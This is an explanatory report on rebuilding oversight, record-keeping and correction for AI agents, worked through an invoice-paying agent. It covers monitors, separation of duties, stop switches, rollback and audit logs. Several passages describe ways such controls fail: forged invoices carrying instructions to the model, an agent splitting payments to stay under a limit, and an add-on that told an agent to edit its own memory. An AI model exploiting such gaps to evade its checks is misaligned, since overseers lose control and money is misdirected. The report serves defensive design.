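# Rebuilding institutional oversight, record-keeping and correction in AI systems

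## What institutional controls do and what AI systems are made of

An institutional control is a rule or routine that an organisation uses to prevent, detect or correct wrong conduct by its members. Examples include account books, second signatures, audits and appeals. Organisations now give some of their work to agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks over several steps by taking actions through software tools. An agent might read a supplier's invoice, look up the order and send the money. Anyone who deploys an agent needs a way to keep it in check, and the controls that already do this for people are a natural place to start. A technical counterpart is a software mechanism meant to do the job of an institutional control.

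Accountants call this whole system internal control. US federal agencies take their rules for it from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) distinguishes preventive controls, which act before an unwanted event, from detective controls, which find the event afterwards. The value of a detective control depends on how quickly somebody then corrects the damage.

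### A payment on paper

Suppose a firm that still works on paper buys twenty chairs for £3,000. A department head writes the order. The storekeeper counts the chairs when they arrive and signs the delivery note. An accounts clerk compares the supplier's invoice with the order and the delivery note, enters the payment in the ledger and writes a cheque. The finance manager countersigns the cheque.

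The clerk records the payment in ink in the ledger, the firm's book of accounts, and enters it twice, once as money leaving the cash account and once as a debt settled. This does little to stop a dishonest clerk from writing a false entry, but a one-sided entry makes the totals disagree, an erasure shows on the page, and anyone who later doubts the payment can find out who recorded it.

The countersignature comes earlier. The bank refuses the cheque without it, so the finance manager can stop a payment before the money leaves the account. Separating ordering from paying prevents one person from inventing a supplier, billing the firm for nonexistent chairs and collecting the cheque without an accomplice. It also helps catch honest mistakes, because a clerk with three documents side by side will probably notice if the number of chairs on the invoice doesn't match the other two.

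If something looks wrong after the cheque has gone out, the finance manager can phone the bank and stop the payment. A halt limits the damage without settling who was right, but it works only until the cheque clears. If the firm did pay the wrong supplier, the clerk makes a reversing entry, which is a new line for the same amount in the opposite direction. This corrects the accounts and leaves the mistake visible, but someone still has to get the money back.

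Complaints reveal problems that the firm's own paperwork missed. For example, an unpaid supplier writes to ask what happened, or an employee tells the auditor that the department head seems very friendly with the firm's chair supplier. Complaints lead to a repair only if somebody has the duty to answer them.

### What the paper leaves out

GAO says, "People are what make internal control work." It also lists human error, collusion and managers who override the rules among the reasons a well-designed system can still fail. Hardly any procedure manuals describe what people contribute, and it is easy to lose when controls are translated into software.

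A signature carries weight because the person who signs has a name, a career and some legal liability. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners collects cases from its members every two years, and its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 frauds that people committed against their own employers. The employers dismissed 68% of the perpetrators and referred 54% of the cases to law enforcement.

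Paper also slows fraud down. A clerk can write only so many bad cheques in an afternoon, and each one spends days in the post and at the bank. The typical fraud in ACFE's cases ran for twelve months before it was detected, with a median loss of $104,000. Institutions can more or less tolerate a year's delay when the thief works at human speed.

Clerks also use discretion. If an invoice meets every formal requirement but lists the department head's home address, a sensible clerk stops processing it, even though no rule mentions home addresses.

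Colleagues are the support that is easiest to overlook. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in ACFE's sample, nearly three times the share of the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. Some of what colleagues notice is unrelated to the accounts. ACFE lists refusal to take vacations among the warning signs with the highest median losses, at $250,000, presumably because someone else would do the employee's work during a vacation. These figures cover only frauds that somebody found and an examiner investigated, and the number that escaped every control is unknown.

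### The parts of an AI system

An AI agent doing the accounts clerk's job is built around a model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text (and often images) and produces text. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers in the function. During a training run, the developer's computers set the weights by repeatedly giving the model examples or tasks, scoring its output and adjusting the weights slightly. The developer also saves checkpoints, which are copies of the system's state that include the weights, and can return to one if the training goes wrong. Training can make the agent less likely to pay an invoice twice, but the developer cannot write a rule into the weights that forbids it.

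In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, and the model works from a prompt, the text it receives for the job. The invoice agent's prompt contains the firm's instructions, the invoice and perhaps some earlier correspondence. The model cannot pay anybody by itself. An ordinary program around it, which engineers often call a harness, scans the model's output for tool calls. A tool call is a single request by an agent to outside software, such as paying £3,000 to supplier 418. The harness passes the request to the banking software, adds the reply to the prompt and runs the model again, repeating this process until the task is finished. Many harnesses also keep a memory and logs. The memory is information saved from one task for use in later ones, and the logs are records that the harness and the tools write as they run.

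How reliably a control works depends on where it is placed. An instruction in the prompt, such as "ask before paying more than £1,000", is like a rule in a staff handbook, in that the model will usually follow it but sometimes will not. A check in the harness or the banking software works regardless of what text the model produces, as long as every payment has to pass through it. The equivalents of the countersignature and the halt therefore fit most naturally at the tool call, and the equivalent of the ledger fits in the logs. Repairs may also require changing the memory or, when the fault is in the model itself, returning to an earlier checkpoint.

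AI systems lack several of the conditions that institutional controls depend on without stating them. A firm can run a thousand copies of one set of weights, and if one copy accepts a forged invoice, a second copy that receives the same text will probably accept it too, so a second approval adds little. An agent can also send more payments in an hour than a clerk writes in a year, which makes twelve months far too long to wait for a tip. The threat of dismissal does not deter an agent, which has no salary to lose, and no court can fine it, so liability falls on the companies that built or operate it. It also has no coworker nearby to notice wrongdoing, although unpaid suppliers will still complain.

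Discretion is a less clear case. Current models notice odd invoices, often better than a tired clerk would. But the invoice enters the prompt alongside the firm's own instructions, so a forger can write instructions into it that the model may follow.

Software also has advantages. GAO notes that automated controls tend to be more reliable than manual ones because they are less prone to human error. A program will compare the order, the delivery note and the invoice every time, and a log can cover every tool call.

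### From office practice to software

The standard starting point for moving office controls into computers is *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), by David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney. Katzke and Ruthberg (1989) reprinted the paper in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, along with the findings of 38 specialists who had met to test it.

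Computer security at the time was largely about secrecy. The US Defense Department's 1983 criteria, known as the Orange Book, relied on secrecy labels for documents and clearances for users. Copying could separate a document's contents from its label, as when someone cuts the classification off a secret page and photocopies the rest. The computer therefore had to ensure that anything a program wrote carried a label at least as strict as that of anything the program had read.

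Clark and Wilson accepted all this as a way of keeping secrets but argued that a business mostly needs to protect its records from improper changes. In an accounts department, the greater danger is that a clerk who is authorized to use the ledger will falsify it. Under the military rules, a user with permission to write to a file could write anything in it. Clark and Wilson proposed replacing this general right to write with the right to run particular programs on particular data.

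They called such a program's work a well-formed transaction, meaning a change to data that can be made only in constrained ways that preserve the data's integrity. They modelled the idea on double-entry bookkeeping. A program that records a cheque must change both the cash account and the matching account for money owed, or neither.

Balanced books can still be false. Both sides of the entry for the invented supplier agree, but the chairs do not exist. A computer cannot check the storeroom directly, so Clark and Wilson adopted the office's separation of duties, which divides a task so that no single person or program can complete it. In their example, different people authorise the order, record the arrival of the goods, record the arrival of the invoice and authorise the payment, which waits for the other steps. They also barred anyone who writes or certifies a program from running it on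 live data, a rule with no exact equivalent in the paper office.

The formal model has four kinds of component. Constrained data items are the protected data, such as the ledger. Unconstrained data items are all other data, including user input. Transformation procedures are the programs that carry out well-formed transactions, and integrity verification procedures check that the protected data are in order, as an accountant does when balancing the books. Nine rules connect these components. People apply the certification rules (C) by examining the programs and lists, and the system applies the enforcement rules (E) whenever it runs.

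| Rule | Requirement | For an agent that pays invoices |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Verification procedures must properly confirm that all constrained data are valid at the time of the check | A reconciliation program really does find mismatches |
| C2 | Each transformation procedure must turn valid data into valid data | The payment program always updates both accounts |
| C3 | The list of who may run what must respect separation of duties | The agent may record invoices and may not also approve them |
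| C4 | Each procedure must write enough to an append-only log for a reader to reconstruct the operation | The log holds the payee, the amount and the identity used |
| C5 | A procedure that takes in unconstrained data must convert them into valid data or reject them | The program rejects an invoice with no matching order |
| E1 | Only certified procedures may change constrained data | Nobody can edit a balance directly |
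| E2 | The system permits only listed combinations of user, procedure and data | The agent's identity has no entry for "approve payment" |
| E3 | The system authenticates every user who tries to run a procedure | The agent has credentials of its own |
| E4 | Only someone with authority to certify may change the lists, and that person may not run what they certify | The agent cannot extend its own permissions |

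The argument for the model is by induction. Let s₀ be the state of the ledger when a verification procedure last found it valid. If the first transformation procedure T₁ turns valid states into valid states, then s₁ = T₁(s₀) is valid. The same holds for s₂ = T₂(s₁), and so on for any number of steps. The argument holds only if the procedures run as if one after another and rule E1 is enforced, because even one administrator who can edit a balance by hand would break it.

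It also needs the certifications to be correct. Clark and Wilson described certification as complex, prone to error and necessary again after every change to a program, and they wanted later research to move as much of the burden as possible into enforcement. The workshop's assurance group reviewed the systems then available or being designed and declared enforcement "a solved problem". Its most serious doubt was whether a real system can have a secure perimeter, and whether the induction is sound for anything but toy systems. The group also doubted whether a set of well-formed transactions is itself well formed. That question matters more with agents, which combine tool calls in orders that nobody examined beforehand. For example, an agent could defeat the purpose of a £1,000 payment limit by making ten payments of £900, each of which satisfies the limit.

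Clark and Wilson left much else to people. Their reply to the workshop listed registering users, validating procedures and setting up the separation of duties. They kept the periodic check of the books against the real world, and agreed with a critic that it is necessary because nobody fully trusts the rest of the method. The check requires something outside the computer to compare the books with. *Commercial Security*, a Cambridge teaching text that calls the 1987 paper a landmark, gives the easy cases of a firm counting its stock and its money. Clark and Wilson conceded that a forecast can't be checked this way until its date arrives. It is easy to check an agent's payments against the outside world, but not its opinion that a new supplier looks trustworthy.

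The hardest remaining problem was that a computer cannot tell whether two identities registered on it belong to the same person. Clark and Wilson called these identities principals and wrote, "It is people who commit fraud, not processes or principals." They proposed more separation of duties, with two people taking part in registering each user. AI agents call into question the premise that fraud comes from people, because a process can now pay a forged invoice without any dishonest employee behind it, and two identities may be copies of one model.

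Designers of agent software have adopted both halves of the model. *Cordon* (2026) applies transactions to tool calls, holding back irreversible effects until a set of checks has passed. In *L3M* (2026), a harness, no party that can author an effect may also authorise it. One model proposes a risky call, and another, which has no tools, judges it. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) requires at least two sources, on separate authenticated channels or under separate administrators, to agree before information in an agent's memory can trigger actions.

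These designs guarantee that the parties are distinct, which is less than the 1987 workshop wanted. Its members ranked having two people do the same task as the weakest form of separation, and put different tasks with conflicting motives at the strong end. A judging model without tools has different powers from the model that proposes the payment. But if both run on the same weights, they probably share blind spots and probably don't have conflicting motives in the sense the workshop meant. Clark and Wilson thought that no computer could determine whether motives conflict, and left that to people.

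## Turning an institutional rule into a technical specification

A finance department can run for years on the rule "large payments need the manager's approval" because its staff know roughly what counts as large, which manager the rule means, and that a nod in the corridor is not an approval. A program has none of this background, so whoever builds the technical version of the rule must supply it, and much of it was never written down.

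From here on, the example is a firm whose agent pays 2,000 supplier invoices a day and gets 1% of them wrong. Both figures are illustrative. The agent makes 20 wrong payments a day: duplicates, payments to the wrong account, payments for goods that never arrived and occasionally a forgery. If nobody noticed for a year, which is how long the typical fraud in ACFE's sample goes undetected, there would be 5,000 wrong payments over 250 working days.

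### From the handbook to a specification

Take the rule "no payment above 5,000 euros without prior approval". Translating it takes six steps.

1. State the failure that the rule prevents. Here, one clerk could send a large sum to the wrong party, by mistake or on purpose. A mechanism can follow the rule's wording and still permit this, for example if the manager approves 300 payments with one click.
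2. List what the rule relies on. The manager handles few enough large payments to read each one, knows the regular suppliers and would have to explain a bad payment to the directors. The clerk cannot sign in the manager's name.
3. Decide whether software can check it. The firm's records contain the amount and the approval. They do not show whether the manager read the invoice.
4. Choose where to enforce it. The candidates are the prompt, the harness, the banking software and a later audit.
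5. Name the evidence, such as a record that ties the approver's identity to this invoice, payee and amount.
6. Name the accountable owner, who answers for the control when it fails and decides whether 5,000 euros is still the right threshold.

Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, provides a notation for much of this. The problem that prompted it was that standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI, set goals and responsibilities but contain no rules that a program could execute. Koch rewrites each candidate control as a tuple:

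κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

Here a is whoever acts, x is the kind of action, r is the resource or outside effect that needs protection, and φ is the precondition. The decision δ can be to allow, deny, escalate, rewrite or only log the action, ε is the evidence, and o is the owner. For the approval rule, a is the invoice agent, x is sending a payment and r is the firm's bank account. The precondition φ is that the amount is at most 5,000 euros or the invoice has a valid approval. If φ holds, the harness allows the payment, and otherwise it escalates the payment to the manager. The evidence is the signed approval record, and the owner is the head of finance.

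The notation is useful mainly because it makes an empty slot easy to spot. But the tuple has no slot for what the original rule relied on, so a builder can fill in all seven entries and still specify an ineffective control. Koch asks at the evaluation stage whether the translation has "narrowed a broad requirement into a misleading heuristic", but it takes less work to ask this before building anything.

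The table below lists the common institutional devices, their technical counterparts and the support that most often goes missing in translation.

| Institutional device | Technical counterpart | Support most often lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger | Append-only log of tool calls, with identities | Somebody who reads it |
| Countersignature | Approval gate in front of the tool call | An approver with time to look and something to lose |
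| Separation of duties | Separate identities, each with limited permissions | Different people with conflicting motives |
| Spending limit | Restricted credentials and a limit in the banking software | A clerk who understands what the limit is for |
| Stopping a cheque | Stop switch, or withdrawal of the agent's credentials | The days before the cheque clears |
| Reversing entry | Rollback, or a compensating action such as a refund | A payee who agrees to return the money |
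| Retraining a clerk | New prompt, further training or an earlier checkpoint | Confidence that the clerk's other habits stay the same |
| Complaint or appeal | Channel that reopens a decision | A person with the duty to answer and the power to change the result |
| Audit | Sampling of logs, and test invoices | An auditor who does not depend on the people under audit |
| Watchful colleagues | Software that flags unusual payments | Knowledge from outside the accounts |

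The missing element is usually a person or a delay, and a firm can sometimes restore it. For example, if the banking software holds every payment until five o'clock, the finance manager regains some of the time that a cheque used to spend in the post.

### Seven conditions for a working control

The oldest systematic account of what such a control needs comes from the US Air Force, which in the early 1970s wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Existing defences were mostly designed to keep outsiders out. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) addressed the harder case of a malicious user who has a legitimate account and can write programs. An AI agent can do much the same things as that user, whether or not anyone intends harm.

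The proposed defence was a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. Anderson required any such mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely.

GCOS III, an existing Honeywell operating system, failed all three requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but programs relied on the operating system's supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with the confinement switched off. The supervisor could not serve as the monitor either, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too large for anyone to analyse completely, and several teams had already broken into it.

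Similarly, a careful check on an invoice agent's payment tool achieves little if the agent can also use a web browser to log in to the bank's website. The requirement that the system always invoke the monitor gives the first condition below, coverage. The requirement that the monitor be tamper-proof gives the second, integrity. The requirement that the monitor be small gives people grounds for believing that it meets the other two. A model with billions of weights is far too large to meet that requirement, so a model may advise on a payment, but a short program should make the final check on what the agent is permitted to do.

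Anderson stated that the reference monitor assumes, among other things, that users are correctly identified, the system is physically secure and the hardware works. It also checks only whether a user is allowed to do something, so an agent authorized to pay invoices can still pay a forged one. A control over agents must therefore meet five further conditions.

| Condition | Meaning | Question for the invoice agent |
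|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every relevant action passes through the control, with no other route (complete mediation) | Can money leave by any way other than the payment tool? |
| Integrity | Those whom the control restrains cannot alter it, its inputs or its records | Can the agent edit the supplier list that the check uses? |
| Independence | The control does not fail for the same reasons as the thing it checks | Would a forgery that gets past the agent also get past the checker? |
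| Decidability | The information available when the control must act settles whether the action complies | Do the firm's records show that the goods arrived? |
| Timeliness | The control acts before the harm, or soon enough to limit it | How many payments leave between the first error and the halt? |
| Reversibility | Someone can undo or offset the action at a tolerable cost | Will the wrong payee return the money? |
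| Authority | A named person or office can act on what the control finds, and will | Who may stop payments on a Saturday? |

Computer scientists use "decidable" more narrowly, for questions that some program can always answer correctly in finite time. The condition here also covers a more common problem, where the information needed to answer the question is in a storeroom and not in the computer.

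A second check can catch more errors if it is independent of the agent. Suppose an independent check catches 90% of wrong payments, whatever caused them. Of the 20 errors a day, 2 get through. If the checker instead runs on the same model as the agent and shares its blind spot for half of the errors, it misses those 10 and catches 9 of the other 10, so 11 get through. In both cases, the log shows a second check on every payment.

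*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska et al., 2026) reports the conclusions of thirty experts who met in Valencia in March 2026. In their view, the person responsible for oversight needs the causal power to intervene, enough access to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures for escalating and repairing problems. Using an agent can undermine each of these in ordinary ways. For example, the supervisor may see only the final output, or another company may hold the logs. This is expert opinion, not an experimental result, but it fits the invoice case well. Authority is the condition most likely to exist only on paper. A night-shift operator who has access to the stop switch but no permission to delay 2,000 payments will probably phone somebody before using it.

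The conditions partly substitute for one another. If an agent files an invoice in the wrong folder, a weekly check is early enough because the invoice is easy to move back. Timeliness matters much more for a transfer to an unknown foreign account. Authority has no similar substitute, because even a perfect alarm is useless if no one can act on it.

### What a monitor can enforce

Some rules can't be enforced by any monitor of a given kind, however well it is built. *Enforceable Security Policies*, a 2000 paper by the Cornell computer scientist Fred Schneider, identifies this limit for mechanisms that observe the steps of one running program and terminate it when the next step would break the rule. Firewalls, the protective core of an operating system, and a payment check in an agent's harness are all mechanisms of this kind.

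A run σ is the sequence of steps the program takes, and p(σ) is true when the run is acceptable. Three constraints follow from the way these monitors work.

1. The monitor has information about one run only. A system therefore complies exactly when p(σ) is true for each of its runs, taken separately.
2. The monitor has no information about the future. If the steps so far, τ, are unacceptable, it must stop the program even if later steps might have put things right, because the program could end before it reaches them. So if p(τ) is false, p(τσ) must be false for every continuation σ.
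3. The monitor must act after finitely many steps. Every unacceptable run must therefore have a finite beginning that is already unacceptable.

Rules that meet all three constraints are safety properties, the technical term for rules of the form "this bad thing never happens". Schneider proved that no monitor of this class can enforce a rule that is not a safety property.

To enforce a safety property, the monitor tracks what has happened so far. In one of Schneider's examples, a program may not send messages after it has read a file, so the monitor needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". An accounts department could use the same design against a common fraud, in which someone impersonates a supplier and asks for a change of bank details. When a supplier's details are changed, the monitor moves that supplier from "confirmed" to "changed" and blocks any payment to them until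 a person has confirmed the new details.

Two monitors that enforce different safety properties will enforce both when run together, so a builder can write many small checks instead of one large one. But a monitor that blocks too much still enforces its rule. For example, an agent that pays nobody satisfies every safety property in this section. A specification therefore also needs a limit on how many correct payments the control may hold up, and that limit can't be derived from the theorem.

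The theorem assumes that the monitor can only stop a run. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) proves that a monitor can enforce some rules that are not safety properties if it can also suppress an action or insert one of its own. A gate that holds a payment and releases it after approval works this way, but it still has information about only one run at a time.

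### Three rules worked through

The rule "No payment above 5,000 euros without prior approval" is a safety property because it forbids a bad event, a payment above that amount with no earlier approval. A finite record is enough to show a violation, and approving the payment afterwards does not undo it. A monitor can enforce the rule because the harness can block the tool call that would make the payment.

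"Payment" is difficult to define. Schneider warned that a program may have many ways to send a message, some buried deep inside it, and that the rule's definition has to include them all. Similarly, an agent might move money by changing a standing order, issuing a credit note or buying gift cards. The monitor must also keep a record of earlier payments, so that the agent cannot split a large payment to stay under the limit. A cap on the weekly total for each supplier prevents such splitting and is also a safety property.

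No finite record can prove a breach of the rule "every complaint is eventually answered". If an unpaid supplier complains in March, the answer could still come in June or in five years. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) calls this kind of rule guaranteed service, meaning that every request at step i has a response at some later step j. It is a liveness property, which requires a good thing to happen at some point, so a monitor that can only halt the agent has no moment at which to act.

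A deadline of ten working days turns the rule into a safety property, because on the eleventh day the record shows the breach. Halting the agent does not enforce the deadline, though, since the clock keeps running. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates the actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failed attempt" by blocking the login. If the rule is "a delivery within three time units of every request", the monitor can only detect a breach, because the event that breaks the rule is a tick of the clock, which it cannot prevent.

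For some purposes, detecting a missed deadline quickly is enough. A builder who wants to enforce the deadline has to tie it to something the monitor controls. The rule could allow the agent no more than 500 further payments while a complaint is open, or block all new payments once any complaint is more than ten days old. Either rule gives the firm a strong incentive to answer, but the monitor can satisfy both by halting the agent permanently and leaving the supplier without a reply. A monitor that can insert actions could acknowledge the complaint itself, but somebody with the authority to settle it would still have to read it.

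The rule "suppliers are treated equally on average" applies to many runs together. Suppose each run handles one invoice, and the firm allows the average wait for payment to differ by at most one day between small and large suppliers. One small supplier's 40-day wait doesn't show a breach, because the averages also depend on how long the other suppliers waited. Clarkson and Schneider make the same distinction with response times. "The average within each run is below one second" is a rule about single runs, while "the average over all runs is below one second" is a rule about the system as a whole. They call rules of the second kind hyperproperties. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable sets of runs, rather than a set of acceptable runs like an ordinary rule.

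The firm therefore needs an audit that compares the groups across many payment records. A monitor that treated a month of operation as a single run could compute the average on the last day, but by then the late payments would already have happened. Payment records also cannot show how the agent would have treated the same invoice from a different supplier. An auditor can test this by submitting pairs of invoices that are identical except for the supplier's name.

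Restricting a system can also make it break a rule about many runs. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that arbitrarily outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. It satisfies a policy that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. A version restricted to outputting the secret does nothing that the first version could not do, but it gives the secret away. In the accounts department, a new fraud check might delay invoices from suppliers with less than a year's history. Delaying a payment breaks no rule about single payments, but the average wait for small suppliers goes up. The auditor therefore has to repeat the comparison after every change, including those that only make the agent more cautious.

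### Choosing where each control belongs

The three rules end up in different places, and Koch offers a rubric for making this choice before building anything. A rule is a good candidate for enforcement while the agent runs if these things are true of it:

- prevention has to come before the action, because a later review would be too late
- the program can observe the relevant facts in advance
- the rule is crisp
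- applying it takes little social or ethical judgement
- mistakes are hard to undo
- the log can show clearly what the control did and to whom

Other rules belong mainly in a different layer, of which Koch distinguishes four. The governance layer sets objectives, owners, thresholds and exceptions. The design-time layer determines which tools and credentials the agent gets. The runtime layer contains checks and gates, and the assurance layer contains audits, incident reviews and monitoring. Ambiguous or high-impact decisions go to a person by default.

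The worked example is a procurement agent that compares quotes, drafts purchase orders and asks for approvals. Two of its five requirements score high: orders may go only to approved vendors, which a program can check against a list of vendor numbers, and a person must approve purchases above 5,000 euros. The requirement that the agent use only the systems it needs scores high to medium and depends mostly on limiting its credentials. The requirement that every action that changes something be attributable and replayable scores medium to high. It spans two layers because logging happens during the run and replay happens afterwards.

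The fifth requirement, that the ranking of suppliers should be "fair, explainable, and contestable", scores low. Koch considers it too open-ended for a fixed check and leaves it to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review of exceptions. The theory of hyperproperties gives a further reason. Even if the firm replaced "fair" with an exact number, the number would probably describe many rankings together, so no check on a single order could enforce it.

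The case also shows that the design-time layer can greatly reduce the work left to the other layers. A list of approved vendors is far easier to enforce if the agent has only procurement tools and limited credentials. Removing the invoice agent's web browser improves coverage more than monitoring the agent's browsing would.

Koch presents this as a design method and has not tested it on a working deployment. The scores are one person's judgement, and two reviewers could easily disagree about a "medium" score. The method seems sound as a checklist for a design meeting, mainly because someone has to explain why a rule belongs in the runtime layer.

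### From one agent to many

So far the specification has covered one agent. Firms often run many, which share memory and pass work to each other. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, argue that oversight then becomes four problems, each with an established discipline behind it. The initials give the disciplines:

- Control theory covers the individual agent. It compares behaviour with a target and corrects the difference, as a thermostat does.
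- Complex adaptive systems theory covers groups of agents, for instance when one agent writes a wrong bank account into a shared memory and forty others use it.
- Supervisory cybernetics covers the people who oversee agents, and whether they can respond to everything the agents might do.
- Engineering operations covers the whole fleet, with methods from the teams that keep large online services running.

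The framework traces more than twenty controls to the failures they prevent, which helps with the first step of the translation. Approval gates guard against both unchecked actions and rubber-stamping, so Telukunta and colleagues reserve them for high-consequence actions. They pair stop switches with quarterly drills and timing records, because an untested switch may not work in practice.

Their most directly usable idea for the invoice agent is an error budget. A firm chooses a service-level objective (SLO), the share of decisions that should be right, and calculates how many errors it will tolerate among N decisions:

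B = (1 − SLO) × N

With an accuracy objective of 99.5% and 2,000 invoices a day, the budget is 10 errors a day. An agent that makes 20 errors a day will use it up around midday. Telukunta and colleagues propose then reducing the agent's freedom and sending more of its decisions to people, and expanding that freedom again when the budget recovers.

This is a sensible way to connect measurement to authority, but the budget shrinks only when somebody finds an error, so a firm that stops looking for errors will keep its budget intact. The count also treats a duplicate payment of 40 euros the same as a forged invoice for 400,000, so a firm would do better to keep a second budget measured in euros.

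The evidence for the framework as a whole is weaker. Telukunta and colleagues collected 62 public incidents involving agents and assigned 52 of them primarily to the individual agent. Of the 62, 51 also involved at least one other level, and they concluded that hardening single agents is not enough. But an AI model did the initial classification, and the first author settled disagreements. When a model from a second company applied the same instructions, its agreement with the first model was 0.643 (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The categories also came from the framework itself, so the results show that incidents can be sorted into its four levels, but not that these are the right four.

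### The legal objection

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) doubt that two of the most familiar devices, the stop switch and the rollback, can be carried over to agents at all. They criticize Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, override or reverse their output, and halt them "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. An agent that pays suppliers is probably not high-risk under the Act, but its builder faces the same technical problem.

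The argument against stop switches is that someone has to specify the triggering events in advance, and agents meet situations that nobody anticipated. In this report's terms, the objection is that stop switches lack decidability. Gardhouse and colleagues add that agents can act faster than people can follow, which undermines timeliness. Rollback requires a safe state to return to, and an agent that takes irreversible actions may not have one, so reversibility may fail as well. They also find a gap in authority, because the Act requires the maker of a system to design oversight measures but does not clearly oblige the firm using the system to implement them, beyond assigning competent people and suspending use when serious risks appear. The objection does not affect coverage, integrity or independence.

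The argument is strong for agents with open-ended tasks. The invoice agent is an easier case because a trigger does not have to describe the unexpected event. "Twice the usual number of payments in an hour" will catch many failures that nobody foresaw, and a finance manager who suspects a problem can press the button without any trigger. But 20 wrong payments scattered among 2,000 barely change the hourly count, so a switch that depends on that count would not trip.

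Until the bank executes the five o'clock batch, the firm can roll back to a safe state by emptying the queue. After that, recovery depends on the bank and on whoever received the money.

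## Choosing what to record and where to capture it

To investigate a wrong payment, a firm has to know what the agent sent, to which account and on whose authority. In a paper office, the ledger held some of this, and an auditor could ask the clerk for the rest. Asking the model works much less well, because the prompt disappears when the run ends unless a program saves it. A model asked a week later why it made the payment will produce a plausible answer with no memory of it. The builder therefore has to decide in advance which facts somebody might need.

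### One entry in full

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, work backwards from the verdict that an auditor wants to reach:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action, c is its context, ν is the finding that the action complied with a stated rule or violated it, r is the chain of people and programs responsible, and σ is whatever protects the record from later changes. If any of the five is missing, the verdict is incomplete or untrustworthy.

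For the invoice agent, an entry that supports such a verdict could look like this (all names and numbers are fictional):

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Entry | 817 of 3 December 2026, run 4411 |
| Agent | payment-agent-05, with its own credentials |
| Principal (the person it acts for) | P. Lindqvist, head of accounts payable, standing instruction 12 |
| Delegation | Lindqvist → invoice-agent-02 → payment-agent-05 → bank transfer tool |
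| Versions | Model release of 14 October, prompt 31, harness 8.2, memory snapshot 660 |
| Inputs | Invoice 2291, order 7702, delivery note 5530 and the record for supplier 418, each with a fingerprint of the file |
| Tool call | Send payment: supplier 418, account ending 3391, 7,840.00 euros, reference 2291, requested at 10:42:07 |
| Policy decision | "Approval above 5,000 euros", version 3: hold. "Bank details confirmed", version 1: pass |
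| Approval | M. Okafor, finance manager, at 11:15:32, for this payee, account and amount |
| Earlier attempts | One, at 10:39:50, refused for lack of a delivery note (entry 811) |
| Outcome | Bank accepted the payment at 11:15:35 for the five o'clock batch |

When the money leaves the account at five, the harness writes a second entry that refers to the first, so nobody has to edit it.

Builders are most likely to leave versions, earlier attempts and delegation out of the record. If the record doesn't show which version of the prompt was in use, a firm can't tell whether a series of wrong payments began with a change to the prompt. Versions of the agent's memory belong in the record too. When Nian and colleagues scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, they found an add-on that contained instructions for the agent to edit the memory file that shapes its later behaviour.

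The earlier attempt changes how the payment looks, because the agent tried to pay before the delivery note arrived. The note appeared just over two minutes later, and a reader may want to know where it came from. The delegation matters because firms increasingly have one agent pass work to another. An entry that named only payment-agent-05 would identify the agent that made the payment but not who asked for it.

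The log records each input as a pointer to the file plus a fingerprint, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does. Copying every invoice into the log would be simpler, but the log would then hold every supplier's bank details and be worth stealing.

### Judging whether a record is sufficient

Each part of the verdict corresponds to what Nian and colleagues call a dimension of auditability. They define two measures for each.

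| Dimension | Measures | A failure by the invoice agent's log |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of the necessary fields in each | It shows 2,000 calls to the payment tool and no payees |
| Lifecycle coverage | Share of phases in the record, such as retries and approvals; total length of the gaps | The refused first attempt is missing |
| Policy checkability | Share of rules that the record can settle; delay between a violation and its discovery | It shows an approval without a time |
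| Responsibility attribution | Share of actions with a complete chain; average length of the chain recovered | It omits the agent that delegated the payment |
| Evidence integrity | Protection on a scale from 0 (none) to 3 (digitally signed entries); time needed to verify it | An administrator can edit an entry |

The two measures of recoverability show why a long log can be nearly useless. Let S be the set of relevant actions and C the subset that left any trace in the record. For each action i, let Nᵢ be the fields needed to reconstruct it and Rᵢ the fields recorded. Then

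coverage = |C| / |S|

fidelity = the average over C of |Nᵢ ∩ Rᵢ| / |Nᵢ|

If reconstructing a payment requires eight fields and the log records only the time and the tool name, coverage is 1 but fidelity is 2/8, or 0.25.

When someone checks a rule against the record, they may find that the agent complied or that it violated the rule, or there may be too little information in the record to tell. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that is missing from every relevant entry, the rule is undecidable however many entries there are. They concede that this is not a deep result, but it is easy to design a log that leaves out a necessary field. For example, the rule "no payment above 5,000 euros without prior approval" depends on the amount, the approver, the time of the payment and the time of the approval. If the log records approval only as a ticked box, an auditor cannot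 use it to distinguish prior approval from approval added after the payment. A field that no program captured usually cannot be recovered later.

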